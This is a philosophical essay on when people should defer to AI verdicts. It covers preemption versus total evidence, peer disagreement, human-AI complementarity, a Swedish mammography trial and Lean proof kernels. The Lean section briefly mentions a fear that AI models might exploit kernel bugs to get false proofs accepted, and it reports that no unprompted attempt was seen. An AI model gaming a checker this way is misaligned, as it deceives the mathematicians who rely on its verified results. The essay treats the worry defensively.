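The argument requires only a difference in error rates, so it seems to apply to machines too. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* notes that Zagzebski allows an authority to be an object or even a strategy. Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that an AI can be an authority in a functional sense, because the knowledge gap, opacity and deference resemble those found with human authorities (summarised in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, 2026). Against this, *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise involves understanding, so accurate predictions are not enough. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*,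 Majszak and Sartori (2026) answer a similar objection by arguing that an AI need not be an expert to be a source of authority. The dealer can leave this dispute open, since a source that understands nothing about coins could still be right about 95 per cent of them.

The size of the gap in reliability matters. Jäger (2022) says in *Epistemic Authority* that we wouldn't normally call someone who is right 80 per cent of the time an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time.

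### Keeping one's own reasons

On the total-evidence view, an authority's verdict is a weighty reason that people should combine with their own reasons. Jäger supports this view with a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who trained as a pilot. After careful calculation, Bocheński planned to cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. The instructor knew the route by heart, but he may never have considered Bocheński's reasons for the plan.

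The same thing can happen to the dealer. Suppose that weight is a telling clue for 100 of her 1,000 coins, and that she can measure it but the AI can't see it in a photograph. She is right about 99 of these and the AI about 60. On the other 900, the AI is right about 890 and she is right about 601. Overall, the AI is still right 95 per cent of the time and she is right 70 per cent of the time. But if she keeps her own verdict on the 100 coins and follows the AI on the rest, she gets 989 right, instead of the 950 she would get by always following the AI. The track-record argument leaves out this possibility because it is based only on the averages.

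To gain the 39 extra correct answers, she has to recognise the right 100 coins. If she also overrules the AI on 100 ordinary coins, she loses about 32 of those answers. This is a serious risk, because people in several experiments on over-reliance had only a limited ability to tell good AI advice from bad.

Defenders of preemption can reply that the AI never had authority over those 100 coins. Constantin and Grundmann argue this way about an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson who looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing has a method at least as good as the astronomer's, so the question falls outside the astronomer's domain. Jäger objects that the layperson has the same method when the comet does appear, so the astronomer would also lose authority when the prediction is correct. Even if the reply works, the dealer needs her own reasons to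 decide which coins fall outside the AI's domain.

Her reasons can also help when they support the AI's verdict. Dormandy argues that an authority's belief together with a good reason of one's own supports a claim better than the authority's belief alone. The dealer's 97.8 per cent is an example. A preemptionist might answer that if the AI already considered the worn edge that convinced her, she is counting the same reason twice. Jäger thinks this charge is hard to establish, because the AI's reliance on the worn edge is a further fact that can support her view of the edge. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much support the fact adds. If the dealer's errors overlapped enough with the AI's, her agreement could even be a reason for slightly less confidence, as the editor's could.

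In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Jennifer Lackey argues that we should never believe preemptively, but also that we should not always add an authority's reasons to our own. Others, including Jäger, accept preemption in some cases, such as when a person has no idea of the answer and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

In the original example, where the dealer has no special information about any coin, both views imply that she should sort the coins exactly as the AI does, but they differ on how sure she should be. Under preemption, she should be 95 per cent sure of the AI's answer for every coin. Under total evidence, she should be 97.8 per cent sure when she and the AI agreed and 89.1 per cent sure when they disagreed. If she can afford to send 320 coins to a laboratory, total evidence therefore favours sending the ones they disagreed on, which include 35 of the AI's 50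 mistakes. A random 320 would include about 16.

### Four reasons to hold back

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the total-evidence view to AI. He thinks that the usual objections to preemption become more serious for AI, partly because an impressive record can lead users to assume that the system has already considered whatever they know. He proposes that a user should defer by default to an AI with an established advantage, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

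- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

These are sensible defeaters, but a user may not know when they apply. The first is fairly easy to apply to a system that hospitals have validated for one kind of scan. A general chatbot has no such boundary, and it answers in the same fluent style whether or not anyone has tested it on similar questions. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* distinguishes identifying an expert from telling when their judgment is authoritative. Similarly, a user may be able to identify a good chatbot without knowing which of its answers to accept.

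A person can notice an AI's recurring errors only if they find out the right answers, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. A bias they share with the AI is even harder to notice, because its results look correct to them.

The third condition is easier to apply, since a user can ask another AI, but it may be met too often or too rarely. If the dealer consults five AIs, each right 95 per cent of the time and with independent errors, at least one will dissent on about 23 per cent of the coins. If she refused to defer every time this happened, she would often ignore four correct verdicts because of one mistake. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) argues more generally that adding competent, independent advisers makes disagreement more frequent. In its simulations, correlated errors reduced visible dissent. Five AIs that share their errors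 might therefore never meet the condition, even when all five are wrong.

Dissent among AIs may also change people's decisions without improving them much. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions, saw the predictions of a panel of AIs, and could then change their answers. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, and people more often kept a correct first answer. But disagreement made them less willing to follow a correct majority, so their decisions were not necessarily more accurate.

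The fourth condition asks the user to guess what the AI considered, but the user can often tell the AI and see whether its answer changes. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga describes a weather forecaster whose judgment he trusts but who doesn't know that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He shouldn't adopt her 5 per cent probability of rain. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser treated in this way a guru, and writes the rule as

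$$P(H \mid \text{adviser has } P') = P'(H \mid X)$$

where $P$ is his own probability function, $P'$ the adviser's, $H$ the claim and $X$ his extra information. The dealer can apply this rule by giving the AI the coin's weight and asking again. She should not mention what she thinks of the coin, because a sycophantic AI might respond to her opinion instead of the weight.

Lange admits that few current systems will easily meet his requirements for authority, which include sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to detect the four conditions. He thinks narrow medical-imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come close. So his default of deferring to the AI doesn't yet apply to most uses of a general chatbot, and users have to weigh its answers themselves.

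### Judging the other party without begging the question

Philosophers have studied a simpler case, in which neither party is the better judge. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen imagines splitting a restaurant bill with a friend who has an equally good record at mental arithmetic. He calculates that each owes $43, but his friend gets $45. Most philosophers agree that he should become much less confident in his answer, and should not think $43 significantly more likely than $45.

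Elga defends this "equal weight view" with an argument that resembles the case of Roxanne's fuel gauge. Suppose you and a friend are equally good at judging horse races, and you both judge a long series of them without ever learning the results. If you could be 70 per cent confident of being right whenever you disagreed, then after many disagreements you could be almost certain that you were the better judge, even though you had learned only that the two of you disagreed.

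His view also covers unequal parties. When you find that an adviser disagrees with you, you should give yourself the same chance of being right that you would have given yourself beforehand in such a disagreement. For the dealer, that is 35 out of 320, or about 11 per cent. If she learns that the coin is one of those with a telling weight, she should use her record on those coins instead.

These verdicts rest on a principle that Christensen calls Independence. When I assess someone's opinion to decide whether to revise my own, I must not rely on the reasoning that led me to mine. The dealer therefore can't argue, "This coin is genuine, the AI says it is fake, so the AI has made a mistake." But she may point out that she weighed the coin and the AI did not, because she could have given that reason before she knew what either would conclude.

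This reasoning does not require the adviser to be a person. Some philosophers explain the duty to take disagreement seriously by our accountability to one another, which would make the duty hard to extend to an AI. Chaturvedi and Kashyap argue in *Conciliation without command* (2026) that this explanation fails within the standard form of the view. Christensen's explanation is that other people's beliefs serve as a check on our thinking. An AI's output can do that too if it is right often enough.

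Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view lets opinions swamp the evidence. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 20 per cent likely, but one person is 70 per cent confident in it, another is 90 per cent confident, and they settle on 80. It would be odd if their compromise made that confidence reasonable. Christensen answers that they have responded correctly to one piece of evidence, their disagreement, but haven't corrected their original mistakes. Likewise, a person and an AI who trade concessions until they agree haven't corrected any mistakes they started with, even if they have responded correctly to their disagreement.

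Independence also seems to give the wrong result when someone has excellent reason to be sure. Suppose Christensen had worked out the bill several times on paper and with a calculator, and his friend, who seemed to have done the same, still said $45. He could reasonably keep his answer. His explanation is that two people who both used such a reliable method would almost never sincerely disagree, so something odd must have happened. He can rule out that he is joking or only going through the motions, but he can't rule out that she is. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends a narrower principle that requires people to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement directly calls into question.

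The officer drafting the case for speed cameras can use Christensen's explanation against the AI's figure of 43 per cent, because she has checked a simple division several times and knows that language models sometimes make arithmetic mistakes. She should be more careful about rejecting an answer merely because it looks absurd. Elga allows people to count an answer's apparent absurdity as a circumstance of the disagreement, but its weight depends on how often such answers have turned out to be wrong. Both of the AI's objections to her draft surprised her, and one was right.

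To meet the demand for independence, a person needs evidence about the AI that doesn't depend on her side of the dispute. If they disagree about a sum, she can use a calculator to score herself and the AI on other sums. A coin dealer can score himself and the AI on coins that a laboratory has already tested. This is much harder for arguments about causes or fairness, because the questions a person might use to score the AI are often disputed too.

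Elga discusses this problem through Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. He thinks Ann need not count Beth as a peer about abortion, because Ann believes Beth is wrong about most of the related questions. Christensen is less sure, since Ann may also know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. If someone applies Elga's answer to AIs and rates them by how well they match her views on related questions, she will end up trusting one that shares her mistakes, and she may dismiss one that could have corrected them.

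Christensen compares two rules that could apply when a person knows almost nothing about the AI. Under the first, she must move towards the other party's view unless she has independent reason to think herself more reliable. Under the second, she must move only to the extent that she has good reason to think the other party at least about as reliable as she is. He prefers the second, because under the first a stranger who disputed everything she believed would leave her with no beliefs. The second rule seems right for an untested AI too, but it lets someone who never looks into an AI's record keep ignoring its objections, so it needs to be combined with some duty to look into that record.

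### When everyone defers

Suppose the dealer sells the coins that both she and the AI judged genuine, with a note saying so. If she judged each coin before seeing the AI's verdict, a buyer can be 97.8 per cent sure that a coin with this note is genuine. If she always adopts the AI's verdict, her agreement adds nothing and the figure is 95 per cent. In both cases she is as accurate as she can be, because the AI's verdict is her best guess even when she disagrees. But copying it hides the 320 disagreements, which include 35 of the AI's 50 mistakes.

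The loss is greater with several dealers. Suppose four dealers judge each coin independently, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and all four reject the AI's verdict on one coin. A dealer who knows only their own verdict and the AI's should think the AI 89.1 per cent likely to be right. The four dealers' verdicts together lower that probability to 39 per cent. In 1,000 coins this would happen about 20 times, and the AI would be wrong in about 12 of those. If each dealer gives way before saying anything, the four will seem to agree with the AI, and nobody will find out that they had good reason to overrule it.

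Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that people who serve as experts for others should judge for themselves, though everyone else can often reasonably defer. In later work Dellsén calls this an "altruistic" reason for thinking for oneself, because it makes an expert consensus more reliable for the people who depend on it. This reason applies only to people others might consult on the question. Someone checking a coin for her own collection can follow the AI without weakening anyone else's evidence. Wright (2024), in *Value of independence between experts*, disputes Dellsén's result and gives a different account of why such independence is valuable. The example of the four dealers doesn't depend on Dellsén's result, only on the dealers' errors being independent and on someone counting their verdicts.

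The dealer can be both accurate and useful to others if she writes down her own verdict before looking at the AI's, sorts the coin as the AI recommends, and passes on both verdicts. She sorts as many coins correctly as she would by copying the AI, and the buyer learns which coins to have tested. Preemptionists can accept this arrangement too. According to Jäger, Zagzebski holds that replacing one's reasons does not mean ignoring them, so the dealer could record what her reasons suggest without basing her belief on them. Jäger doubts whether people can stop using a reason they still have in mind and think is good, but if the dealer writes her verdict down first, there is at least a record of what her reasons suggested.

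A person who gives way to the AI still has to pass on the verdict she reached alone. If a buyer asks whether she thinks a coin is genuine, she might honestly answer yes because the AI persuaded her, and the buyer might count her answer as a second opinion, independent of the AI's. She needs to say something like "I judged it a fake, but I'm following the AI."

This method requires her to examine 1,000 coins, and she has little reason of her own to do so because her verdicts never change how she sorts them. If she gets bored and starts guessing, her verdicts will still be independent of the AI's, but the buyer can again be only 95 per cent sure of the coins on which she and the AI agree. The rate of disagreement may reveal this. It should be about 32 per cent if she is judging as well as before. It would rise towards 50 per cent if she guessed, and fall towards zero if she began looking at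 the AI's answer first.

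## Does a good joint record justify accepting the result?

Someone who buys a coin from the dealer sees the coin and the dealer's note, but not how the dealer and the AI reached their verdicts. A patient whose doctor consulted an AI is in a similar position, and so is a regulator who has to decide whether hospitals may work that way. They usually can't judge the reasoning, but they can ask how often the doctor and the AI have been right when working together in this way.

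### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Scientists faced this problem with computer simulations long before AI chatbots existed. A simulation takes so many steps that no person could check them all. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its justification. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that scientists can still be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism. They borrow an example from Goldman, in which a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next one will be good, while a lucky one from an unreliable machine doesn't.

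On Goldman's view the process only has to be reliable, and nobody has to know that it is. Durán and Formanek ask for more. Scientists who rely on a method to establish that a simulation is reliable must also have reasons for trusting that method. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence for a simulation's reliability:

- Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
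- Robustness analysis tests whether models with different structures give the same result.
- The techniques used have a history of successes and failures.
- Experts know which assumptions are sound and what range of results to expect. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source by itself.

Robustness analysis is another argument from agreement. In Durán and Formanek's example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak. One modeled individual people, and the other modeled populations linked by travel. But both started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in those conditions. Durán and Formanek also admit that they can't say where the chain of reasons for trusting one method after another ends, which is the problem of the criterion again.

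*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) applies the view to algorithms in general. But a patient gets a diagnosis from a doctor who has used an algorithm, so *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) assesses the person and the AI together. On its definition, an outsider is justified in believing that a joint result is good enough for its purpose if and only if a reliable interaction between the person and the AI produced it. The interaction includes a protocol for how the person consults the AI and uses its output. A dealer who writes down her verdict before seeing the AI's follows a different protocol from one who looks at the AI's verdict first. One dealer's record therefore doesn't measure the reliability of the other's procedure, even if both have the same AI and the same skill.

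A person and an unreliable AI can be fairly reliable together. Ferrario and colleagues imagine Jack, a mathematics student who uses a free chatbot that sometimes invents steps. Jack makes it show alternative calculations, tries extreme cases and compares its answers with his textbooks. His friend Lloyd, who forgot to do the homework, has some reason to accept the answers Jack gives him, because Jack and the chatbot have regularly corrected each other's mistakes. Lloyd would have more reason if someone had properly tested the chatbot on mathematics.

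A person and a good AI can also form an unreliable pair. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026), a rescue robot's screen shows the label "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Trained users' record with the robot is therefore weak evidence about what novices will believe.

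### Better than either alone

Researchers often judge a pair by whether it achieves complementarity, which Ferrario and colleagues define as follows. Let $D$ be a set of cases whose right answers are known, and let $L$ be a measure of error, such as the share of wrong answers. The pair achieves complementarity on $D$ if

$$L_{\text{team}}(D) < \min\{L_{\text{human}}(D),\ L_{\text{AI}}(D)\}$$

The coin dealer's error rate was 0.30 and the AI's was 0.05. When she kept her own verdict on the 100 coins for which weight was informative and followed the AI on the other 900, the joint error rate was 0.011. This was 0.039 lower than the AI's alone, so the pair showed complementarity. If she had copied the AI every time, there would have been no complementarity, although 95 per cent of the results would still have been right.

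Ferrario and colleagues have four reservations about using complementarity as the standard:

- No settled theory explains why or when it should arise.
- People can calculate it only once they know the right answers, so it can't tell a doctor whom to believe about today's patient.
- It is relative. If a doctor is right 30 per cent of the time, an AI 35 per cent and the two together 40 per cent, they achieve complementarity, but no patient should rely on them. A good average can also hide a group of patients for whom the pair does worse.
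- It ignores how large the gain is and what it costs.

They propose subtracting cost from the gain, so the net gain is $\Delta - \lambda c$, where $\Delta$ is the reduction in error, $c$ is the cost, and $\lambda$ is the smallest reduction in error an institution would accept per unit of cost. If the dealer takes three minutes to weigh a coin, she spends five hours on the 100 coins and gets 39 more verdicts right. That is about eight minutes per extra correct verdict, which may be worthwhile for gold coins but not for pennies.

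They conclude that complementarity, where a pair outperforms both of its members, is evidence of reliability. But complementarity doesn't guarantee that a pair is reliable, and a pair can be reliable without it. For instance, a doctor who always followed a perfect AI would never be wrong, but the pair would do no better than the AI alone. A patient should therefore care more about the pair's error rate than about whether the pair outperforms its members. The comparison matters more to a hospital, which could choose to use the AI or the doctor alone.

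### How pairs have done so far

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tests with different scales. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The pair did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

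The pattern has held for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 (or 0.20 without the outlying experiments). Part of this shortfall may arise because picking the better one after seeing both scores slightly overstates how good it is when the scores are close.

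The pairs did better when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. This is only an association, and the experiments varied so much that their average is a poor guide to any particular clinic. Still, knowing that a doctor checked an answer with an AI is generally a reason to expect a better answer than the doctor would have given alone, but not a reason to expect a better one than the AI would have given alone.

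Readers of this analysis are in the outsider's position, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. OpenAI's GPT models did most of this work, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 audited samples of it. Claude agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions based on abstracts and 83 per cent of those based on full papers, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes from 30 papers. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked some papers by hand. They point out that agreement between the two AIs does not show that the work is accurate by an independent standard.

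### Breast screening in Sweden

Most clinics find out late, if at all, whether a diagnosis was right, but breast screening programmes often find out within two years, when a woman whose scan looked normal is diagnosed with cancer. Doctors call this an interval cancer. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, used interval cancers to test a procedure that combines radiologists with AI. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

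The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In one, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The AI also highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists (The ASCO Post, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*).

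| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that the AI procedure did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent, and it succeeded. It did not show that the procedure lowers the rate, despite AusDoc's headline. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

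The rise in the share of cancers found at screening is less likely to be due to chance. It came mostly from finding more cancers, about 340 compared with 260, calculated from the reported rates. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and we can't tell how many from two years of follow-up. The AI procedure also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

For a woman invited to such a screening, this is strong evidence that the new procedure is about as safe as the old one or safer. The trial tested the whole procedure, which is what Ferrario and colleagues say outsiders need. But it provides little evidence about mutual checking, because the AI sorted the scans and marked suspicious spots and did not raise objections to a radiologist's conclusions. The radiologists could also see its marks, so their readings were not independent of the AI.

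No group had its scans read by the AI alone, so the trial also can't show complementarity. It can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of giving the riskiest scans a second reader either, so the improvement might have come entirely from better use of the radiologists' time.

### Which past cases count?

A procedure can be more reliable for some results than for others. The Swedish figures imply that only about 30 per cent of women with a positive result from the AI procedure had cancer, because cancer is rare and 1.5 per cent of healthy women also got a positive result. Fewer than two in 1,000 of the women it cleared were diagnosed with cancer within the follow-up period. The procedure's good record therefore justifies a cleared woman in believing that she probably doesn't have cancer, but it doesn't justify a woman with a positive result in believing that she does.

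A patient might want a record for people more like her, with the same age, symptoms and medical history, but the closer the match, the fewer past cases there will be. Suppose a clinic has diagnosed 20 patients with her rare condition and made no mistakes. A procedure that is wrong one time in ten would still have a 12 per cent chance of producing that record. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argues that reliabilists need a method for choosing which cases to measure reliability over. Outsiders, however, often have to rely on whatever cases somebody has tested.

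The wrong choice can be disastrous. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had a good record on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity was too large a number for the space the software reserved for it.

Durán also considers a face-recognition program that worked well until people started wearing surgical masks. He recommends suspending trust when conditions change, and restoring it when the old conditions return or someone shows that an improved program works under the new ones. This seems right, but someone has to notice the change. Everyone could see the masks, but a hospital might not notice that its patients had gradually become older.

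Humphreys raises a different objection, that a single outrageous error can destroy trust in a system even if it hardly changes the error rate. If a program that has correctly identified thousands of suspects then places an innocent person at a crime scene, people may stop trusting it even though such errors are rare. Durán suggests running the program again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, the program has a defect, and if it doesn't, the error may have been bad luck. This test is useful only once somebody has recognised the error, which is hard when a person and an AI both believe the result.

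How good the record must be also depends on what is at stake. Schmidt and Blatt argue that a rate of true beliefs high enough for a minor decision may be too low for a police officer using a robot's radiation map to search a suspected bomb laboratory. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, hold that even a justified belief in a medical AI's result doesn't by itself justify acting on it. For example, a patient can reasonably believe a diagnosis and still refuse the operation.

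### When the model changes

A joint record can go out of date when the company replaces the model, even if the new model is better. The coin dealer got 989 coins right by keeping her own verdict on the 100 with a telling weight and following the AI on the rest. Suppose the company then releases a version that gets all 100 of those coins right, up from 60, but only 870 of the other 900, down from 890. The AI's own score rises from 950 to 970. But if she keeps dividing the coins the same way, the joint score falls from 989 to 969, one less than she would get by always following the AI.

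A user can adjust to an update in the AI if she finds out about it. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want institutions to track versions, tell users what has changed, and retest the user and the AI together after updates. They also point out that users learn from experience, so a beginner's record may not fit the same person a year later.

A problem can take a long time to show up in the record. At the Swedish trial's rate, a clinic that screens 5,000 women a year would expect about eight interval cancers from each year's screening. If an update raised that number to ten, the clinic would have to wait up to two years for all of them to appear, and even then it couldn't tell the increase from chance. Regulators can detect smaller changes by pooling results from many clinics, provided the clinics report which version they used.

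### When the right answer never comes

For some questions, nobody ever finds out whether the pair was right. Durán and Formanek note that climate scientists have too little data to rely mainly on validation, so expert knowledge matters more in their field. Ferrario and colleagues give the example of Clarice, a forensic examiner who uses a speaker-recognition tool to compare recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. The court's verdict doesn't settle who made the call, because the court may have relied on her report.

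Clarice's laboratory can still test her and the tool on recordings whose speakers it knows. The resulting record is useful as long as the test recordings are as short and noisy as the real ones. The laboratory also uses the tool only in conditions for which it has been validated, and has other examiners review the work. Ferrario and colleagues think these practices would do more to justify a judge's trust than any small gain from combining Clarice with the tool.

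The head teacher who asked an AI for a rule about late coursework has no test cases with known correct answers, as there are when a recording's speaker is known. She could compare her decisions with those of a panel of experienced heads, but the record would show only how well she and the AI match the panel. If they all shared a prejudice, decisions based on it would count as successes.

A high score can also measure the wrong thing. Durán describes a program that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95 per cent accuracy. It matched facial traits between two sets of photographs, without any account of what leads people to commit crimes. Durán considers its accuracy the wrong kind of evidence for trusting it. A regulator should therefore ask what the answer key measured as well as how often the answers matched it.

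### Results without reasons

Even an excellent record may not satisfy an internalist, who wants someone to have the reasons why a claim is true. Hila distinguishes reflective knowledge, which requires access to those reasons, from the reliable transmission of what others have established. For example, someone who has followed the proof that there are transfinite numbers (numbers for the sizes of infinite collections) has reflective knowledge that they exist, while someone who believes this because mathematicians do has it only by reliable transmission.

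On Hila's account, a community's knowledge is justified when three conditions are all met: people in each field examine the reasons for its claims, reliable channels carry the results to everyone else, and people maintain the habits that keep the examination and the channels working, including checking their sources. Not everyone has to follow every proof. A commuter can cross a bridge without knowing any engineering because engineers know and apply the standards, and can revise them when something goes wrong.

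If the engineers also start accepting an AI's answers without examining them, the commuter's trust loses part of its basis. Hila argues that people who give up understanding become less able to oversee systems that make mistakes. Errors then spread more easily, and later models have less reliable human work to learn from.

Hila regards language models as channels for what people have already reasoned out. That description is now incomplete, since AI audits have found false statements in published theorems that expert mathematicians had missed. But the worry that people will have less incentive to examine reasons themselves doesn't depend on it, and more capable models may weaken that incentive further. Hila allows that if the quality of shared knowledge fell, people might have a new incentive to reason for themselves.

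A reliabilist can reply that Hila already accepts much of reliabilism. Hila agrees that reliability is necessary for knowledge, and that people get most of what they know through channels they trust. A community can also discover that a procedure is failing without understanding how it works. If interval cancers doubled across Sweden after an update, health officials would know something was wrong even if nobody could explain how the AI reads a scan.

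This reply works well for breast screening, although the warning might come two years late. It doesn't work for the head teacher's rule, because no later event will show that the rule was unfair. People can discover a mistake there only by examining the reasons. Hila's objection is therefore strongest where ground truth is missing, which is also where a good record is hardest to establish.

Durán also replies that a community's debates and tests are among the things that make an algorithm reliable. He allows this scrutiny to override the other evidence when the assessment leaves out an important factor. In one of his cases, a program wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Her doctors could have found the mistake by looking at her medical history. A reliabilist can therefore require some people to examine reasons without requiring every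 patient to do so. This concedes a good deal to Hila, because those people must still know enough to recognise a mistake.

They may also need to know something about how the system works. Alvarado (2024) argues in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that judging a system's reliability requires facts about its internal features, and that the difficulty of understanding its errors is a separate problem. Ferrario and colleagues reply that an assessment can include internal features when they are available, and that monitoring makes errors easier to detect.

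Schmidt and Blatt give this work to independent certifiers, who would receive a list of the system's main parts, the problems its developers expect and what they have done about them. The certifiers would also examine how users are trained, because they have to assess the person and the system together. A patient could then rely on a certificate without understanding either her diagnosis or the AI. This is reasonable only if the certifiers have better evidence than a high rate of agreement between doctors and the AI, because that rate would also rise if the doctors stopped checking the AI's output.

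## What does a formal proof checker add?

In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics manuscripts written by its models, covering 372 open problems. Referees could not read that many in any reasonable time. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 had needed repairs. But 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof for Lean, a program that accepts or rejects a proof step by step. Lean's result doesn't depend on what the person or the AI thinks of the proof, so it can be used to check both their judgments.

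### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians and uses it mainly for its library, Mathlib, which contains a large body of checked mathematics. To have Lean check a theorem, a user must supply its statement and proof in Lean's formal language.

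Lean's home page includes the theorem that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor. The example first defines a number $n$ as prime if it is greater than 1 and no $k$ between 1 and $n$ divides it. It then states that for every $n$ greater than 1, some prime $k$ divides $n$. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed whether or not anyone can prove it.

In Lean, a statement describes the kind of object that would count as its proof, much as "whole number" describes the kind of object that 7 is. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The full proof of a theorem is one large expression, called the proof term, built from such pieces. People and AIs usually write short commands instead of the term itself, such as one that splits the problem into two cases, and Lean builds the term from those commands.

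A small program, the kernel, then reads the finished term and works out what each piece proves. In the example, either $n$ is prime and is its own prime factor, or some smaller $k$ greater than 1 divides it. In the second case $k$ has a prime factor $p$, and the proof must still show that $p$ divides $n$. It uses a library rule that if $p$ divides $k$ and $k$ divides $n$, then $p$ divides $n$. The kernel rejects the term unless it contains proofs of both conditions for the same $k$. Finally, it checks that the whole term proves the stated theorem.

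The kernel checks every proof the same way, regardless of who or what wrote it. A careless AI can waste a lot of computing time, but it can't get a false statement past a working kernel unless it adds assumptions. Lean can list the assumptions behind any proof, and mathematicians normally allow only three standard ones. They also look for the word "sorry", which a writer can put in place of a missing proof.

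### Bugs in the kernel

Lean's kernel is software too, and in August 2026 the developers had to explain bugs that could have let it accept a false statement. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people feared an AI might exploit one instead of doing the proof. He had not seen any AI try this without being told to.

Lean's users have long run important proofs through several kernels written by different people, in the hope that a bug in one will not be in the others. Breitner has added a kernel called con-leche, which Claude wrote under his close supervision. It comes with a formal proof that it will never accept a false statement. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that the official Lean kernel checked this proof, which assumes the consistency of a standard kind of set theory.

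Using one kernel to check another differs from Roxanne's circular reliance on her fuel gauge. For mistakes in their programming to let a false theorem past both kernels, the official kernel would have to go wrong twice, once about the theorem and once about con-leche. The proof about con-leche doesn't cover the compiler, which turns the program into machine instructions. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, with a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same method. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug.

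### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers began arguing about computer proofs long before Lean. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof needed a computer to check well over a thousand configurations. Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician could survey such a proof, meaning read it through and confirm each step. He concluded that people believe the theorem partly because of the experiment of running a computer program. He therefore thought they know it the way they know facts of physics, rather than a priori (independently of experience).

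Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that relying on a computer can still give a priori knowledge. A student who learns a theorem from a lecturer has to hear the words, but hearing them only gives her access to the theorem and is not her evidence for it. Burge held that a person may accept an intelligible message without evidence about its source, as long as she has no reason to doubt it. He extended this to computers but allowed that such knowledge is fallible.

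Burge's default is hard to apply to a language model, because the model's wrong answers are as intelligible as its right ones and its users have many reasons for doubt. The default suits a proof kernel better, but once people knew about the August bugs, they had a reason to doubt the kernel too. They responded by repairing the program and running proofs through other checkers, which looks much like the experimental support Tymoczko described. Whether the resulting knowledge counts as a priori makes little difference to how sure anyone should be of the theorem.

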